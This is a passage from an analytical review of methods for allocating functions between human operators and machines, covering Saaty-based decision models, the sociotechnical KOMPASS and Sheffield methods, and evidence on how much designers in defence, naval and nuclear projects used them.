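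In *A Decision Model for Cognitive Task Allocation*, Papantonopoulos and Salvendy applied Saaty's process more narrowly than this example does. They used it only to compare how well people and computers would perform, and left economic factors and job design for a later stage. Their hierarchy has four levels. The designer breaks a function into the mental processes it requires, sets performance criteria for each process, and uses them to judge the capacity of a person, a computer, or the two working interactively. In the dissertation on the model, *A decision model for cognitive task allocation*, the criteria include validity, scope and speed. Saaty's process then combines the judgements into a weighted average for the whole function.

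The scores that make up the average are probably the most useful part, because they show where a designer should split a function, as Pulliam and colleagues advised. For example, a factory may have to reschedule its work after a machine breaks down. If a person scores 0.8 on estimating the repair time, weighted 0.6, and 0.1 on reordering the waiting jobs, weighted 0.4, the average is 0.52. This narrowly favors the person, although the computer should obviously do the reordering.

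Papantonopoulos and Salvendy also tested the model, whereas most proposals of this kind have not been tested. Two groups designed the task allocation for production planning in a flexible manufacturing system, in which computer-controlled machines can switch between products. One group used the model and the other had no decision support. The group with the model identified performance requirements and trade-offs better and showed less bias in its decisions. Because the other group had no aid, the test can't show whether the weights and averages helped or whether a plain checklist would have worked as well. The test also compared only designs on paper, so it doesn't show that a factory would run better.

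Including an interactive option can cause what decision theorists call rank reversal, where adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. In the standard version of Saaty's process, the scores on each criterion add up to 1, so a new option reduces the existing scores, by a larger proportion on some criteria than on others. In the pump example, with weights of 0.32 for safety, 0.32 for cost and 0.36 for job quality, the operator beats the automatic switch by 0.51 to 0.49. The team then adds a shared option, in which the switch proposes starting the pump and the operator confirms. If this option is as safe as the automatic switch and matches the operator on cost and job quality, it wins with 0.35, but the automatic switch now comes second with 0.33 and the operator last with 0.31. If the shared option later proved impossible to build and the team took the runner-up, they would install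 the automatic switch, even though the operator wins when only those two are compared.

Better data would at least improve the scores. The NATO workshop that Beevis and Essens describe concluded that designers should test allocation decisions as early as possible, using computer simulations, quick prototypes or trials in which people operate a simulated system. The waterworks team could try both ways of starting the pump on a simulator and replace the guessed safety scores with a count of late or failed starts. The team would still have to judge how much a good job is worth compared with a cheaper pump, because a simulator can't measure that.

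## Sociotechnical methods: KOMPASS and the Sheffield method

Sociotechnical methods consider job quality well before engineers have settled most of what the machine will do, rather than adding it afterward as one more criterion in a weighted score. Their developers hold that a machine that fits the work badly will also produce less, an idea that comes from studies of British coal mines.

### The coal-mining studies

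After the Second World War, mines brought in major new machinery and productivity fell. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London investigated why. Grote and colleagues recount that before the change, small groups had worked the coal. Their members could do one another's jobs and organised their own work, and their pay depended on all the coal that three shifts hauled from their part of the seam. After the change, larger groups each specialised in one part of the process. A shift deputy coordinated them, and each group's pay depended on its own task.

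The new arrangement coped badly with disturbances. Suppose the shift cutting under the coal leaves a stretch uncut, so the next shift can't load it. Miners in the old groups would have had the skill to finish the cutting and a reason to do it, but specialised loaders had neither. The Tavistock researchers identified this lack of direct coordination as the main cause of the lost productivity. McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, add that the machinery made the miners' jobs less varied. Motivation fell and absenteeism rose, which limited the machinery's usefulness.

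The researchers also found a seam where fairly autonomous groups of miners exchanged roles and shifts with little supervision, according to a first-hand account quoted on the blog Eight to Late. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high, in sharp contrast to the conventional parts of the same pit. Comparing parts of one pit rules out some explanations, such as different owners. But the seam may have been easier to work, or keener miners may have chosen it, so the contrast is weaker evidence than a trial would have been.

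This research produced three principles. A work system is open, so it must continually deal with disturbances from inside and outside. It has a technical part and a social part, which work by different rules. Designers should optimise the two parts jointly and judge success by how competently people handle disturbances. Eric Trist, one of the Tavistock researchers, thought that a group could control a wider range of disturbances than the same people reporting separately to an outside supervisor.

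A disturbance of this kind would be hard to find on a list of human and machine strengths. The cutting and the loading might each be correctly assigned to a person or a machine while nobody was able to deal with a failure between the two tasks.

### The KOMPASS criteria

Grote, Wäfler and colleagues developed KOMPASS at ETH Zurich, mainly for automated production. It turns the general aim of complementarity into 18 criteria that a team can use to assess an existing system or design a new one. Four concern human-machine interaction, eight concern each person's task, and six concern the work system, such as a production group or department.

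The four human-machine criteria are based on the idea that people should be able to control the technical system, which requires them to understand, predict and influence what it does. The invented examples below again use the small waterworks, where a machine adjusts the chlorine dose every second because no person could.

| Criterion | Meaning | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process transparency | Operators can understand and predict the automated process | A screen shows the dose, the readings behind it and the expected dose for the next hour | A green light shows that the system is running |
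| Dynamic coupling | Operators can vary how closely the machine ties them down | Operators can check the sensors at any time within two days, from the tank or the control room | Operators must answer a prompt at one panel every 20 minutes |
| Decision authority | Operators have active control of the process | Operators can change the target dose within legal limits | The supplier sets the target and operators can only acknowledge alarms |
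| Flexibility | The allocation can change during operation | Operators can take over the choice of target during a flood and hand it back later | The software always chooses the target |

Dynamic coupling, the least familiar of these, covers a person's choice of when, where and how to carry out a step, and how much attention to give it (Černetič and Blatnik, 2005, *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*). The right choice depends on the situation, so an operator may want to watch the dose closely during a flood and hardly at all on a quiet night.

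Price's matrix assigns the chlorine dose to the machine, which completes the allocation of that function. With KOMPASS, a team still has most of its decisions to make, because the same automatic controller could have a high or a low value on all four criteria. The criteria also depend on one another, so a team shouldn't treat a high value on one as compensation for a low value on another. For example, operators who can change the target but can't see the readings can't use that authority sensibly.

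The eight criteria for an individual's task are:

- task completeness
- planning and decision-making requirements
- communication requirements
- opportunities for learning and personal development
- variety
- transparency of the work flow
- influence over working conditions
- temporal flexibility

Completeness has two senses, both from action theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people plan and regulate their actions. A task is sequentially complete if the same person prepares the work, carries it out and checks the result. It is hierarchically complete if it mixes routine actions with harder thinking. The task of someone who only loads parts into a machine is incomplete in both senses. Transparency of the work flow is about the surrounding work, such as whether the loader knows where the parts come from and who needs them next, while process transparency is about the machine.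 Temporal flexibility means having some freedom over when to do the work.

The six criteria for the work system are closer to the coal-mining research:

- task completeness
- independence of the work system
- fit between regulation requirements and regulation opportunities
- polyvalence of its members
- autonomy of work groups
- boundary regulation by superiors

"Regulation" means dealing with disturbances, so the third criterion is whether a group has the means to deal with the disturbances it faces. The miners who found uncut coal lacked the means to cut it, so the fit was poor. A work system is independent if trouble elsewhere doesn't immediately stop it, for example because it keeps a small stock of parts. Polyvalence means that members can do one another's jobs. Under boundary regulation, a supervisor handles the group's dealings with suppliers and other departments and leaves the work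 inside the group to its members.

None of the 18 criteria measures speed, accuracy or cost. Grote and colleagues want work that is efficient, safe and sustainable, and they expect these results to follow from well-designed tasks and controllable machines. A team using KOMPASS would still need to forecast whether the machine could perform its part, and such forecasts gave Pulliam and colleagues a lot of trouble.

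### From analysis to requirements

The design process has four phases.

1. **Project organisation.** The company sets up a design team from several disciplines and arranges for the people affected to take part.
2. **Expert analysis of the existing work system.** Analysts apply the criteria to the work as people do it now.
3. **Reflection on the design approach.** The team examines its own assumptions about what people and technology should contribute to the new system.
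4. **Derivation of design requirements.** The team turns its conclusions into requirements for the technology, the organisation and the skills of the staff.

The third phase has no counterpart in Price's matrix or in a weighted score. Suppose the waterworks manager wants more automation because "operators make mistakes". The leftover principle rests on the same view of people. Once the manager has said this openly, an operator can reply that the night shift also catches mistakes, including the software's. The team may then notice that it has records of the mistakes operators made but none of the mistakes they caught.

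Grote and colleagues warn that assumptions about what good work is can badly disrupt a democratic discussion and create resistance that nobody can overcome. They therefore intend the guidelines to help participants pool their specialised knowledge and to make the team better at understanding such systems in future projects.

Turning the criteria into requirements still takes judgement. A team might agree that process transparency is poor but disagree about whether operators need a new display, more training or a smaller area to look after. Grote and colleagues give no rule for trading one criterion against another, so KOMPASS doesn't produce a verdict the way a weighted score does. They also acknowledge that the criteria support a good balance within each task but not the joint design of the points where tasks meet.

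### A machine-tool example

The difference between KOMPASS and a comparison of abilities is easiest to see when both are applied to the same equipment. In this invented example, a factory buys a computer-controlled milling machine with a robot loader to make pump housings from metal castings. One team allocates the work by the comparison principle, and another uses the KOMPASS criteria.

| Function | Comparison of abilities | Design with KOMPASS |
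|---|---|---|
| Write the cutting program | Software in the planning office | The software drafts it, and the operator tests and adjusts it at the machine |
| Load the castings | Robot | Robot, from a rack that the operator fills at a convenient time |
| Control the cutting speed | Machine | Machine, with a display of the cutting force and an override within safe limits |
| Measure finished parts | Automatic gauge | Automatic gauge, with the operator following the trend and deciding when to change the tool |
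| Order the day's batches | Scheduling software | Operators, within the week's deadlines |
| Clear faults | Operator | Operator |

Each choice in the middle column is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the operator with a job that consists of waiting for a fault. In the right-hand column the robot still loads, the machine still controls the speed and the gauge still measures, so the factory loses little automation. The operator's task is more complete because it includes preparation and checking, and it gives them practice in understanding the machine before anything goes wrong.

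Suppose a batch of castings arrives harder than usual and starts breaking tools. Under the first design, the operator can remove a broken tool but can't alter the program, so production stops for 45 minutes while someone in the planning office works out what happened. Under the second design, the operator sees the cutting force rise and deals with the problem at the machine by lowering the speed, which takes 5 minutes.

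If testing and adjusting the program under the second design adds 15 minutes to every batch and saves 40 minutes on a hard one, the factory gains time only if more than 37.5% of batches (15 divided by 40) are hard. A factory with very uniform castings would produce more under the first design, although its operators would have a worse job. The KOMPASS criteria don't include this calculation, so a team that wanted to defend the second design on grounds of output would have to do it separately.

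Someone who favours comparing abilities could add the missing function, "respond to unusual castings", to the first team's list and give it to the operator. The operator would then also need access to the program, a display of the cutting force and enough experience of adjusting programs to know what to change. Those needs affect two other rows of the table, and a team that decides row by row is likely to miss them.

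### Where researchers applied KOMPASS

The criteria were in use before the full method appeared. *Criteria for the complementary allocation of functions in automated work systems* (Grote, Weik and colleagues, 1995) describes them and their use in simultaneous engineering, where a company designs a product and its manufacturing process at the same time. Such projects suit KOMPASS well because the technology can still be changed.

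The PSIM project later combined KOMPASS with Integral Organizational Renewal (IOR), a Dutch sociotechnical approach, in a software tool for improving assembly work. The developers used KOMPASS to analyse existing work and IOR to design new work, partly to make up for KOMPASS's weakness between tasks. A team using IOR first decides how to divide the flow of orders. A furniture maker, for instance, could run tables and chairs as two independent flows, each with its own sales, preparation and assembly. The team then gives the group working on each flow as much control over it as possible.

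Černetič and Blatnik published the scores from an application at Iskraemeco, a Slovenian manufacturer of electricity meters with more than 2,000 employees. Its production staff used a computer system to order components just in time, meaning almost exactly when and where they needed them. The system handled about 360 components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones, with about 90 delivery requests a day. The factory kept only small stocks near the production line.

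The study took more than a year. The researchers learned the underlying software, ran the real application in a "component delivery game" in their laboratory, and visited the factory several times. They translated the KOMPASS materials into Slovenian, replaced unfamiliar terms and adapted the criteria from production to services. Each criterion normally had two pages of explanation for use in interviews. They also listed a fifth human-machine criterion, on whether the machine provides enough information and lets the user filter it. The final ratings came from a long interview with the staff who had developed the application and those who maintained it.

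The evaluator gave each criterion a weight of 0, 1 or 2 for importance and a value from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). The score was the weight multiplied by the value. The averages below are calculated from the published scores, with one score of "3-4" counted as 3.5.

| Level | Number of criteria | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work system | 6 | 3.75 | 2, for adapting the means of control to what the work requires |
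| Individual tasks | 8 | 4.4 | 2, for thinking and planning |
| Human-machine allocation | 5 | 3.0 | 2, for flexible function allocation |

Černetič and Blatnik concluded that the system could improve most in how it allocated functions between people and machines, particularly by making the allocation more flexible. Their paper reports no change to the delivery system.

Multiplying each rating by the criterion's importance makes the diagnosis less certain than it looks. A score of 2 for flexible allocation could mean "acceptable" on an important criterion or "bad" on a very important one, which would be far more urgent. A team that started with the lowest scores could also choose the wrong criterion, because a very important one rated "acceptable" scores 4, while an important one rated "good" scores 3. The highest score in the study, 8 for communication and collaboration, must come from a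 double weight. If that criterion had been weighted as important rather than very important, the average for individual tasks would fall from 4.4 to 3.9, close to the average for the work system.

The choice of raters is a more serious weakness. Černetič and Blatnik list developers, maintenance staff and researchers as participants, but not the production workers who requested components or the suppliers who delivered them. Developers may not know whether their system leaves a worker enough time to plan. The study shows that a team could adapt KOMPASS to a different kind of work and complete the assessment, but not that the assessment was right or that acting on it would have improved deliveries.

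### The Sheffield method

A second sociotechnical method came from the University of Sheffield, where Chris Clegg had worked on the 1989 method for computer-integrated manufacturing. Clegg, Older Gray and Waterson made the general case for a sociotechnical approach in *The Charge of the "Byte Brigade" and a Sociotechnical Response* (2000) and described the method in *A Sociotechnical Method for Designing Work Systems* (2002).

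In their method, participants first consider how to organise the overall work system, then how to divide tasks among people, and only then how to divide tasks between people and machines. At each stage they use decision criteria that cover jobs, the organisation and the technology. The intended participants include the system's end users as well as its designers.

The middle stage fills a gap in Price's matrix, which has a single axis for human performance and so treats all the people as one. Suppose the crew in a ship's operations room has to identify unknown vessels and aircraft. They could divide the work by sensor, with one person watching radar and another listening to sonar, or by area, with each person using every sensor for one part of the sea. Software that combines the sensor readings would take over work that falls between two people under the first arrangement, but would assist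 one person with a fairly complete task under the second. A design team that began by asking whether software should combine the readings would probably keep the existing division by sensor without discussing it.

In the trial reported in 2002, workshop participants used the method to redesign part of a naval command and control system. The researchers then evaluated the method from the participants' views. These views help show whether a team can follow the stages, but not whether a ship would work better with the new design. The trial still went further than a description by the inventors, because the participants had to apply the criteria to a real kind of work.

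Clegg also published general principles for sociotechnical design in 2000, and McKay and colleagues use seven of them as a framework. According to these, design is systemic, depends on values and involves choices. It should reflect the needs of the business, its users and their managers. It is an extended social process, people's social circumstances shape it, and no single solution is best everywhere. McKay and colleagues connect allocation with the older principle of minimal critical specification, under which designers should specify as little as possible about how people do their work. People can then find the best way themselves, within limits such as safety and cost.

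That principle is hard to reconcile with any formal method of allocation. A team that follows all three Sheffield stages could specify a great deal, down to which crew member confirms which kind of contact. The team can reduce this conflict by using the method to decide what to leave open. For the operations room, the team might specify only that a person must confirm any contact before the ship acts on it, and let each crew decide who does so.

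In 2013 Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd restated the approach in *Function allocation in complex systems*. They wanted to move function allocation from decisions about single tasks to the design of whole work systems, which is known as macroergonomics. They argued that function allocation concerns the people who commission and sponsor a system as well as those who design, implement and use it. They also argued that teams should make allocation decisions early, base them on evidence, discuss them in terms of risk, and revisit them with techniques such as scenario planning, in which participants work through several possible futures.

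At the waterworks, the managers and operators could ask what would happen if the standby pump's automatic switch failed on a night with one operator on duty, how likely that was, and who would bear the consequences. They would no longer have to agree on a safety score for the switch. They could also repeat the questions for a future in which the works has half its present staff. An allocation that depends on a second operator might look sound today but dangerous with half the staff.

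The 2013 article deals mostly with how to conduct the decision and less with which function should go where. De Winter and Dodou's objection to complementarity, that designers cannot tell from it whether to automate a given function, therefore applies more to the restatement than to the 2002 method. Later work supplied some tools. *Systems scenarios* (Hughes, Clegg and colleagues, 2017) presented a scenario tool for designing work systems. McKay and colleagues proposed computer simulations in which simulated workers follow rules and interact, so that designers can compare allocations before building anything. Their case was a restaurant where one team takes orders and another prepares the food.

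The meaning of "complementary" also changed. In McKay and colleagues' summary of the 2013 article, a complementary allocation lets functions move between people and machines as circumstances change. In KOMPASS, flexibility of this kind is only one of 18 criteria, and a fixed allocation could still do well on the other 17. Two teams that both say they want complementary design may therefore have different aims.

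### The charge of built-in values

Critics of sociotechnical design have long complained that its practitioners favour self-regulating teams so strongly that they are closed to other solutions, and that the workers' participation therefore isn't genuine. The Dutch approach, IOR, gives some support to this charge. Grote and colleagues write that a typical IOR project results in a flat organisation based on self-managed, decentralised teams. If most projects have the same result, the participants may not have decided much.

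KOMPASS leaves more open, but its criteria also clearly favor people's freedom to decide things for themselves. By a rough count, half of the 18 are directly about this freedom, including decision authority, temporal flexibility and the autonomy of work groups. Grote and colleagues admit the preference. They say their approach rests on a view of people as capable of self-determination and development, and that the resulting designs give individuals, teams and departments as much opportunity for self-regulation as possible.

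They reply that KOMPASS balances experts' criteria against full participation by the people affected. This works only if participants can reject a criterion. Suppose the operators of the milling machine say they don't want to plan the day's batches, because they prefer a predictable job they can forget about at home. If the team accepts this, the criterion was only a suggestion. If an expert overrules them in the name of autonomy, the operators have neither real participation nor real autonomy.

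Another defence of preferring autonomy is that it improves performance as well as jobs. It did so in the coal mines, where people on the spot could deal with trouble faster than a supervisor could. How far this is true varies between workplaces. In the machine-tool example, autonomy improves performance only when more than 37.5% of batches are troublesome, so this defence cannot justify preferring autonomy everywhere.

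Many supporters would not want to justify sociotechnical design by its performance anyway. Enid Mumford, a leading figure in the field, called it "more a philosophy than a methodology" (quoted in *Proceedings of STPIS'18*, 2018). She considered its value system its most important contribution and believed employees' rights and needs deserved as high a priority as the non-human parts of the system.

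The alternatives to KOMPASS also have built-in values. A designer who follows the cost principle, for example, gives no weight to job quality unless someone can put a price on it. KOMPASS's values are therefore a reason to reject it only if they are wrong or hidden. They are fairly visible in a list of 18 named criteria, but much harder to see once a team has multiplied and averaged its ratings, as in the Slovenian study. A reader who sees only that a system scored 3.0 can't tell how much of the score reflects a preference for autonomy.

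### Technology chosen before the method begins

The other long-standing criticism is that joint optimisation rarely happens. The company chooses the technology, and sociotechnical designers then fit the organisation around it. Design teams often bring in sociotechnical tools when little of the equipment can still change. McKay and colleagues describe a similar problem with user-centred design and co-design. By the time these begin, someone has already decided which functions the technology will carry out, and often nobody can later establish who decided or why.

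Grote and colleagues trace the problem partly to theory. Early writers on organisations treated technology and the work itself as the same thing. In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that an organisation's structure depends on its technology. By 1983 he had changed his mind, arguing that top managers' interests and the organisation's structure also shape its equipment, and that supposedly narrow technical decisions leave a lot of room for choice.

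KOMPASS partly answers this criticism. Its four human-machine criteria lead to requirements for the technology itself. In the waterworks, a team could require the dosing controller to display its readings and let operators change the target. The IOR sequence goes further, because a team designs the flow of work and its control before redesigning the information system and the process technology.

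Both answers work only if the company can still specify or choose its equipment. A small waterworks that buys a standard controller will get whatever display the supplier provides. But the same technology can make very different demands on people depending on how a company introduces it, and the waterworks could still decide who sets the target dose, whether operators rotate between jobs and how much training they receive. It would have little influence over process transparency, which may be the criterion that matters most when the controller fails.

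In 2013, Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd proposed involving the people who commission and sponsor a system, who can still change the purchase. A manager who signs the contract for the controller can insist on a better display while the system is still being specified. But the manager may have no reason to ask for one, since the cost comes out of the purchasing budget and the benefit goes mainly to the operators on the night shift.

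## How far designers used these methods

Every system that combines people and machines has some allocation of functions between them, whether or not anybody planned it. The evidence reviewed here concerns whether design teams used an explicit method to decide that allocation, early enough for the result to change the design. Most of it comes from defence and nuclear power, where governments buy or license the systems and have rules about how companies design them.

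### American defence and aviation around 1980

In 1979 and 1980 a consultancy called BioTechnology, Inc. studied function allocation for the US Department of Defense, examining the published literature and the histories of recent procurements. Defence regulations required function allocation as a step in the design cycle, and several methods were available. Yet according to Pulliam and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, the study found no published case of anyone allocating control functions in an orderly way across a whole system.

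This is the most direct evidence that designers ignored the methods, but the finding is narrower than it appears. A team that had carefully allocated the functions of one subsystem, such as a radar display, would not have counted. The 1974 air traffic study by Mertes and Jenney presumably would not have counted either, since it ranked tasks for automation without deciding who would do each one. Pulliam and colleagues also present the finding as one about the literature. They don't say what the procurement histories showed, although those would be the better place to look for a project that nobody wrote up.

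The company also had an interest in the answer. It recommended that somebody develop a practical method, and in 1982 it began developing one itself for the US nuclear regulator. The finding may still be right, and a consultancy could also have sold its services in applying a good existing method. But nobody independent appears to have repeated the search.

In 1982, participants in a NASA workshop on human factors in space similarly saw "no systematic, widely applied technology" for dividing functions between automated systems and the pilot. Pulliam and colleagues quote this in a footnote to support their own finding. The participants knew the field but did not base this judgement on a count of projects. It would still be true if a few aircraft makers had good methods of their own.

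Pulliam and colleagues also reviewed five aids that were more elaborate, a mixture of simulations, procedural guides and information systems. Most had either never reached a working form or relied on large collections of human performance data that didn't exist yet. Designers could hardly have used these, so it is slightly unfair to call them "seldom used". The description fits the simpler lists better, because anyone could have used one.

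Little had changed six years later, according to a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had directed the 1983 work. In *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, Knee and Schryver (1989) wrote that final designs rarely reflected any practical concern for the operator's role. They thought the Fitts list and its variants had had minimal impact on design. No general method had emerged since, and allocation remained "a relatively qualitative art" that depended on expert judgement.

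Knee and Schryver did not question designers or examine a set of projects. Much of their account of allocation comes from a literature review by Price and others, the companion volume to the 1983 report. The defence study, that report and the 1989 paper share many of the same people and documents, so they are not fully independent sources. There is a hint in the 1989 paper about whether designers used the 1983 method. Knee and Schryver describe Price's two-axis plot as one of several rules for allocating functions, and they mention no plant whose designers had used it. Pulliam and colleagues had reported no use of it either, apart from a preliminary trial of the part that evaluates a proposed allocation, on ventilation controls at a plant called Grand Tower.

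Systems designed without these methods could still be good. Pulliam and colleagues point to the early motor car, which had a fairly satisfactory arrangement of controls by the 1920s without any formal attention to human factors. Its designers drove cars themselves and could take a new design from concept to road test in 6 to 18 months. Pulliam and colleagues also credit some of the good designs in more complex systems to engineers who thought intuitively about users. A search for formal methods would not find allocations made this way.

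### What NATO and naval designers used

The NATO study group that reviewed human factors techniques between 1988 and 1991 found that function allocation techniques were the weakest class. According to Beevis and Essens, the techniques that project teams were said to use had a narrow range and little detail, and the ones that human factors writers recommended were no more mature than they had been twenty years earlier.

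So some projects did use some approach to allocation, and the NATO group's complaint was about its quality. The American defence study instead found no orderly allocation across a whole system. Both findings could hold if project teams were making rough judgements of the "man is better at" kind about parts of their systems. Beevis and Essens don't say how many projects did this, so we can't tell from their review whether such judgements were routine or occasional.

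The group then held a workshop to improve matters. Participants reported improvements to existing approaches and many more factors for designers to consider, but nobody presented a new technique. Beevis and Essens conclude that the approach to function allocation had not changed significantly in thirty years. The developers of KOMPASS had already published their criteria by then, so this conclusion may reflect who attended the NATO workshop as much as the state of the field.

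A 1997 review examined the methods in the literature and those that designers of naval systems used in practice. The researchers described what is distinctive about a naval environment, set requirements for methods used there, and judged both sets of methods against them. They found discrepancies between the requirements and both sets, and between the two sets themselves.

This study is better evidence than a literature search because the researchers dealt with practice directly. It suggests that naval designers allocated tasks in ways other than those researchers had written for them, and that they had no obvious reason to switch, since the published methods did not fully meet naval needs either. The study covers only one industry, and designers may describe their team's work as more orderly than it is.

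Later writers have cited the same review for a broader claim, that the Fitts list or some variant of it was still the most widely used allocation technique. The claim rests on the opinions of practitioners already involved in applying such methods. These practitioners are the people most likely to know what human factors specialists use, but their opinions are weak evidence about projects that employed no such specialist. The evidence also concerns the 1990s, so it can't establish what designers were doing when later writers repeated the claim.

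Even if the Fitts list was the most widely used technique, it could still have been rare. Suppose that 16 of 20 project teams use no explicit technique, three consult a version of the Fitts list and one uses a decision matrix. The list is then the most widely used technique, although 85% of the teams don't use it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that designers used formal methods at all, because the list has no steps, minimum scores or weights.

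### Designers at work

In a study published in 2004, researchers watched ten system designers allocate mental tasks between people and computers in three scenarios about planning and controlling production. They recorded the decisions and had the designers talk through their thinking as they worked.

The designers chose an automation technology early in their deliberations and then treated the allocation as a matter of applying it. Textbook accounts of system design recommend analysing the users' requirements thoroughly before deciding anything about technology. A designer who instead decides in the first ten minutes that a factory needs an automatic scheduler will spend the rest of the session finding work for it to do. The human planner gets the remaining tasks, even though nobody chose to allocate functions by this leftover principle.

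The study had only ten participants, and its scenarios had no budget, supplier or customer. Talking aloud may also have changed how the participants thought. The tendency would probably be stronger in a real project, though, because a company has often bought or promised a technology before the designers start.

The researchers argued that the designers' behaviour was not simply a mistake, because designers understand a problem partly by proposing a solution to it. An early idea about technology is therefore a working hypothesis. The formal procedure in the 1983 nuclear report also has the team choose a tentative engineering solution before it allocates any functions. Pulliam and colleagues thought the main fault of earlier procedures was that they stopped with an untested hypothesis about who should do what. Their own procedure puts each proposed allocation through a series of tests, and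 the team tries again to allocate any function that fails.

A designer who starts from technology may therefore still be following a sound method. To judge this, it would be important to know whether the designer ever gives up the first idea after testing it. The naval review and the defence study can't show this, and a short session with invented scenarios gives a designer few chances to discover that the first idea was wrong.

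### Crew sizes in the US Navy

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, provides the most detailed comparison of actual projects. Its report *Military Personnel* (2003) examines whether the Navy was designing ships in four programmes for the smallest crew that could do the job safely. Auditors read planning documents and interviewed officials, contractors and specialists between June 2002 and April 2003.

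They looked for human systems integration, a wider approach to designing systems around the people in them. It centres on function allocation, in which analysts assign each of a ship's functions to people, software or hardware. It also covers training, safety, workload and health.

| Programme | Use of human systems integration | Goal for crew size |
|---|---|---|
| DD(X) destroyer | Strong emphasis from early in the programme | Cut the crew by about 60 to 70% from the previous class |
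| T-AKE cargo ship | Some use, but not for the ship's main mission | No specific goal, though the Navy expected a somewhat smaller crew |
| JCC(X) command ship | No comprehensive plan early on | No formal goal |
| LHA(R) amphibious assault ship | No comprehensive plan early on | No formal goal |

The T-AKE cargo ship is the most revealing case because the Navy left the ship's main job, transferring supplies to other ships at sea, out of the analysis. The programme's documents show that the team used human systems integration, but not how it divided that job between people and machines.

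Four programmes can't represent the whole Navy, and the auditors examined these four because members of Congress had asked about them. Three were still at an early stage. The Navy had recently cancelled one, the command ship, but the assault ship's team might still have added a plan later. GAO warned that the Navy could miss savings if it did not start early. Navy analyses showed that by the second major decision point in a programme, design and schedule decisions had already fixed roughly 85% of a ship's lifetime cost, although the Navy had spent less than 10% of it. A team that starts allocating functions after that point therefore has few decisions left to make.

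The audit also examined crew reduction, which is slightly different from the use of allocation methods. GAO wanted smaller crews because the crew is the largest expense over a ship's life. The destroyer programme set its crew target at the outset, which gave the team a reason to plan its analysis. But a team that must remove more than half the crew can assign a function to people just because they do it better only if it finds savings elsewhere. The team was therefore partly applying the cost principle, though with a more careful procedure.

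Smaller crews don't show that designers allocated functions well either. The Navy reduced the crews of some surface ships after 2000, and Congress later asked whether the assumptions behind the new numbers were valid. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) says in its title that the Navy "Needs to Reassess Its Metrics and Assumptions" for crewing and training.

The Navy's own specialists gave a more favourable account. The *FY11 Naval Human Systems Integration Management Plan* (2010) describes a team that used a cockpit simulator for a new version of the Hawkeye aircraft to check lighting, equipment, usability and how well the cockpit fitted people's bodies. The findings led to changes in communications, navigation and the mission computer, and in the crew's tasks and roles. The Navy reported savings of more than $1 million.

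In this case, evidence did change an allocation. The team tested the allocation with a simulator, as the NATO workshop recommended, but the plan contains no record of anyone using a matrix, checklist or score. Whoever chose the example for the plan also had good reason to pick a success, and the saving is small for a military aircraft. Welch (1994), who worked for the firm Carlow International, used a similar example from military radar to show how moving functions between people and equipment can improve a system. A single example from a consultant shows that reallocation was possible in a defence project, but not how often anyone tried it.

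### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest exception to the claim that designers seldom used formal allocation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews twelve elements of an applicant's human factors programme, including the analysis and allocation of functions. For each element, its guidance lists what the applicant must submit and the criteria that reviewers will apply.

In an early version of its guidance, the NRC gave two reasons for reviewing the design process, and neither was a belief that one particular method worked. The first applications to certify new reactor designs didn't include detailed design information, so reviewers had no finished control room to inspect. Experience had also shown that many important human factors problems arise early in design, and reviewing the process let the NRC examine decisions while the applicant could still change them.

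A documented allocation can still be a record of decisions that engineers made on other grounds. The waterworks team could analyse its functions, decide that operators should set the target for the chlorine dose, and then look for a controller that allows it. Or it could buy a controller first, find that operators can set the target, and then write a report explaining why they should. Both approaches could produce the same report, citing the same criteria. A reviewer could tell which one the team had followed only from the dates, or from a record of an allocation that the team had changed its mind about.

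Two applicants' documents suggest which version is closer to practice. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* sets out in advance how the company would do the analysis. A later report on the results would show that the company had followed the plan, which was one of the requirements the regulator would check before closing the matter. This arrangement proves that the company carried out the steps, but doesn't require the steps to have changed anything.

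But the same plan also made later design work depend on the allocation. Other specialists were to analyse in more detail the functions assigned to people and the actions needed to supervise the automation. They would use this analysis to confirm the allocation and to decide what the operators' displays and controls must provide. Workload estimates from the allocation would determine which scenarios the company used to test whether the crew was large enough. If Mitsubishi Heavy Industries followed the plan, an error in the allocation would show up later as an overloaded crew or a missing display.

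The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for another reactor design, gives mixed evidence on whether designers used these methods. It requires a technical justification for each difference in automation, presumably from earlier plants. A team working this way inherits an allocation and justifies only the changes. That is sensible for a reactor, since operators have years of experience with the old allocation, but nobody may ever have examined the functions that stayed the same.

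The report also allows functions to move as the design develops, for example because of operating experience or later analyses. Anyone who proposes a change to the initial design of the operators' displays and controls must check how it affects the allocation documents and consider the full set of criteria for automation. This would stop an engineer on a conscientious team from accidentally changing someone's job while redesigning a screen, though a careless team would make the change first and then update the document to match.

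The regulatory documents therefore show that companies planned and recorded allocations, which probably had some influence on displays and staffing. The documents don't show that the allocations determined what the machines did. Fuld, a critic with experience of nuclear design, argued in 2000 that function allocation was a useful theory but not a practical method.

The guidance also calls for an allocation but does not prescribe a single technique. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), a conference paper about revising that guidance, repeats its broad definition of function allocation. An applicant could satisfy that definition with Price's matrix, a checklist or a reasoned argument.

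Researchers are still looking for suitable techniques. *Function Allocation: Myths, Process, and Emerging Methods* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports initial findings from a systematic literature review. It reduces the start of any allocation process to asking whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, the team has to divide the work. The reviewers wanted techniques that suit current technology and do more than describe the roles people and automation will play.

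A national laboratory was still searching for a method in 2025, more than forty years after Pulliam and colleagues offered one, which suggests that the industry had no agreed favourite. Plants may still have allocated functions, since the same laboratory follows the regulator's guidance when it plans control-room upgrades. The 123 works that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed show which methods researchers wrote about, but not how much designers used them. A method with ten papers may have had no users outside the universities that produced them.

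### Grading the claim

Designers in some industries seem to have seldom used these methods, but designers in at least one industry used them more often. The grades below apply to explicit methods that a team used during design.

| Setting | How well "seldom used" holds up | Evidence that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
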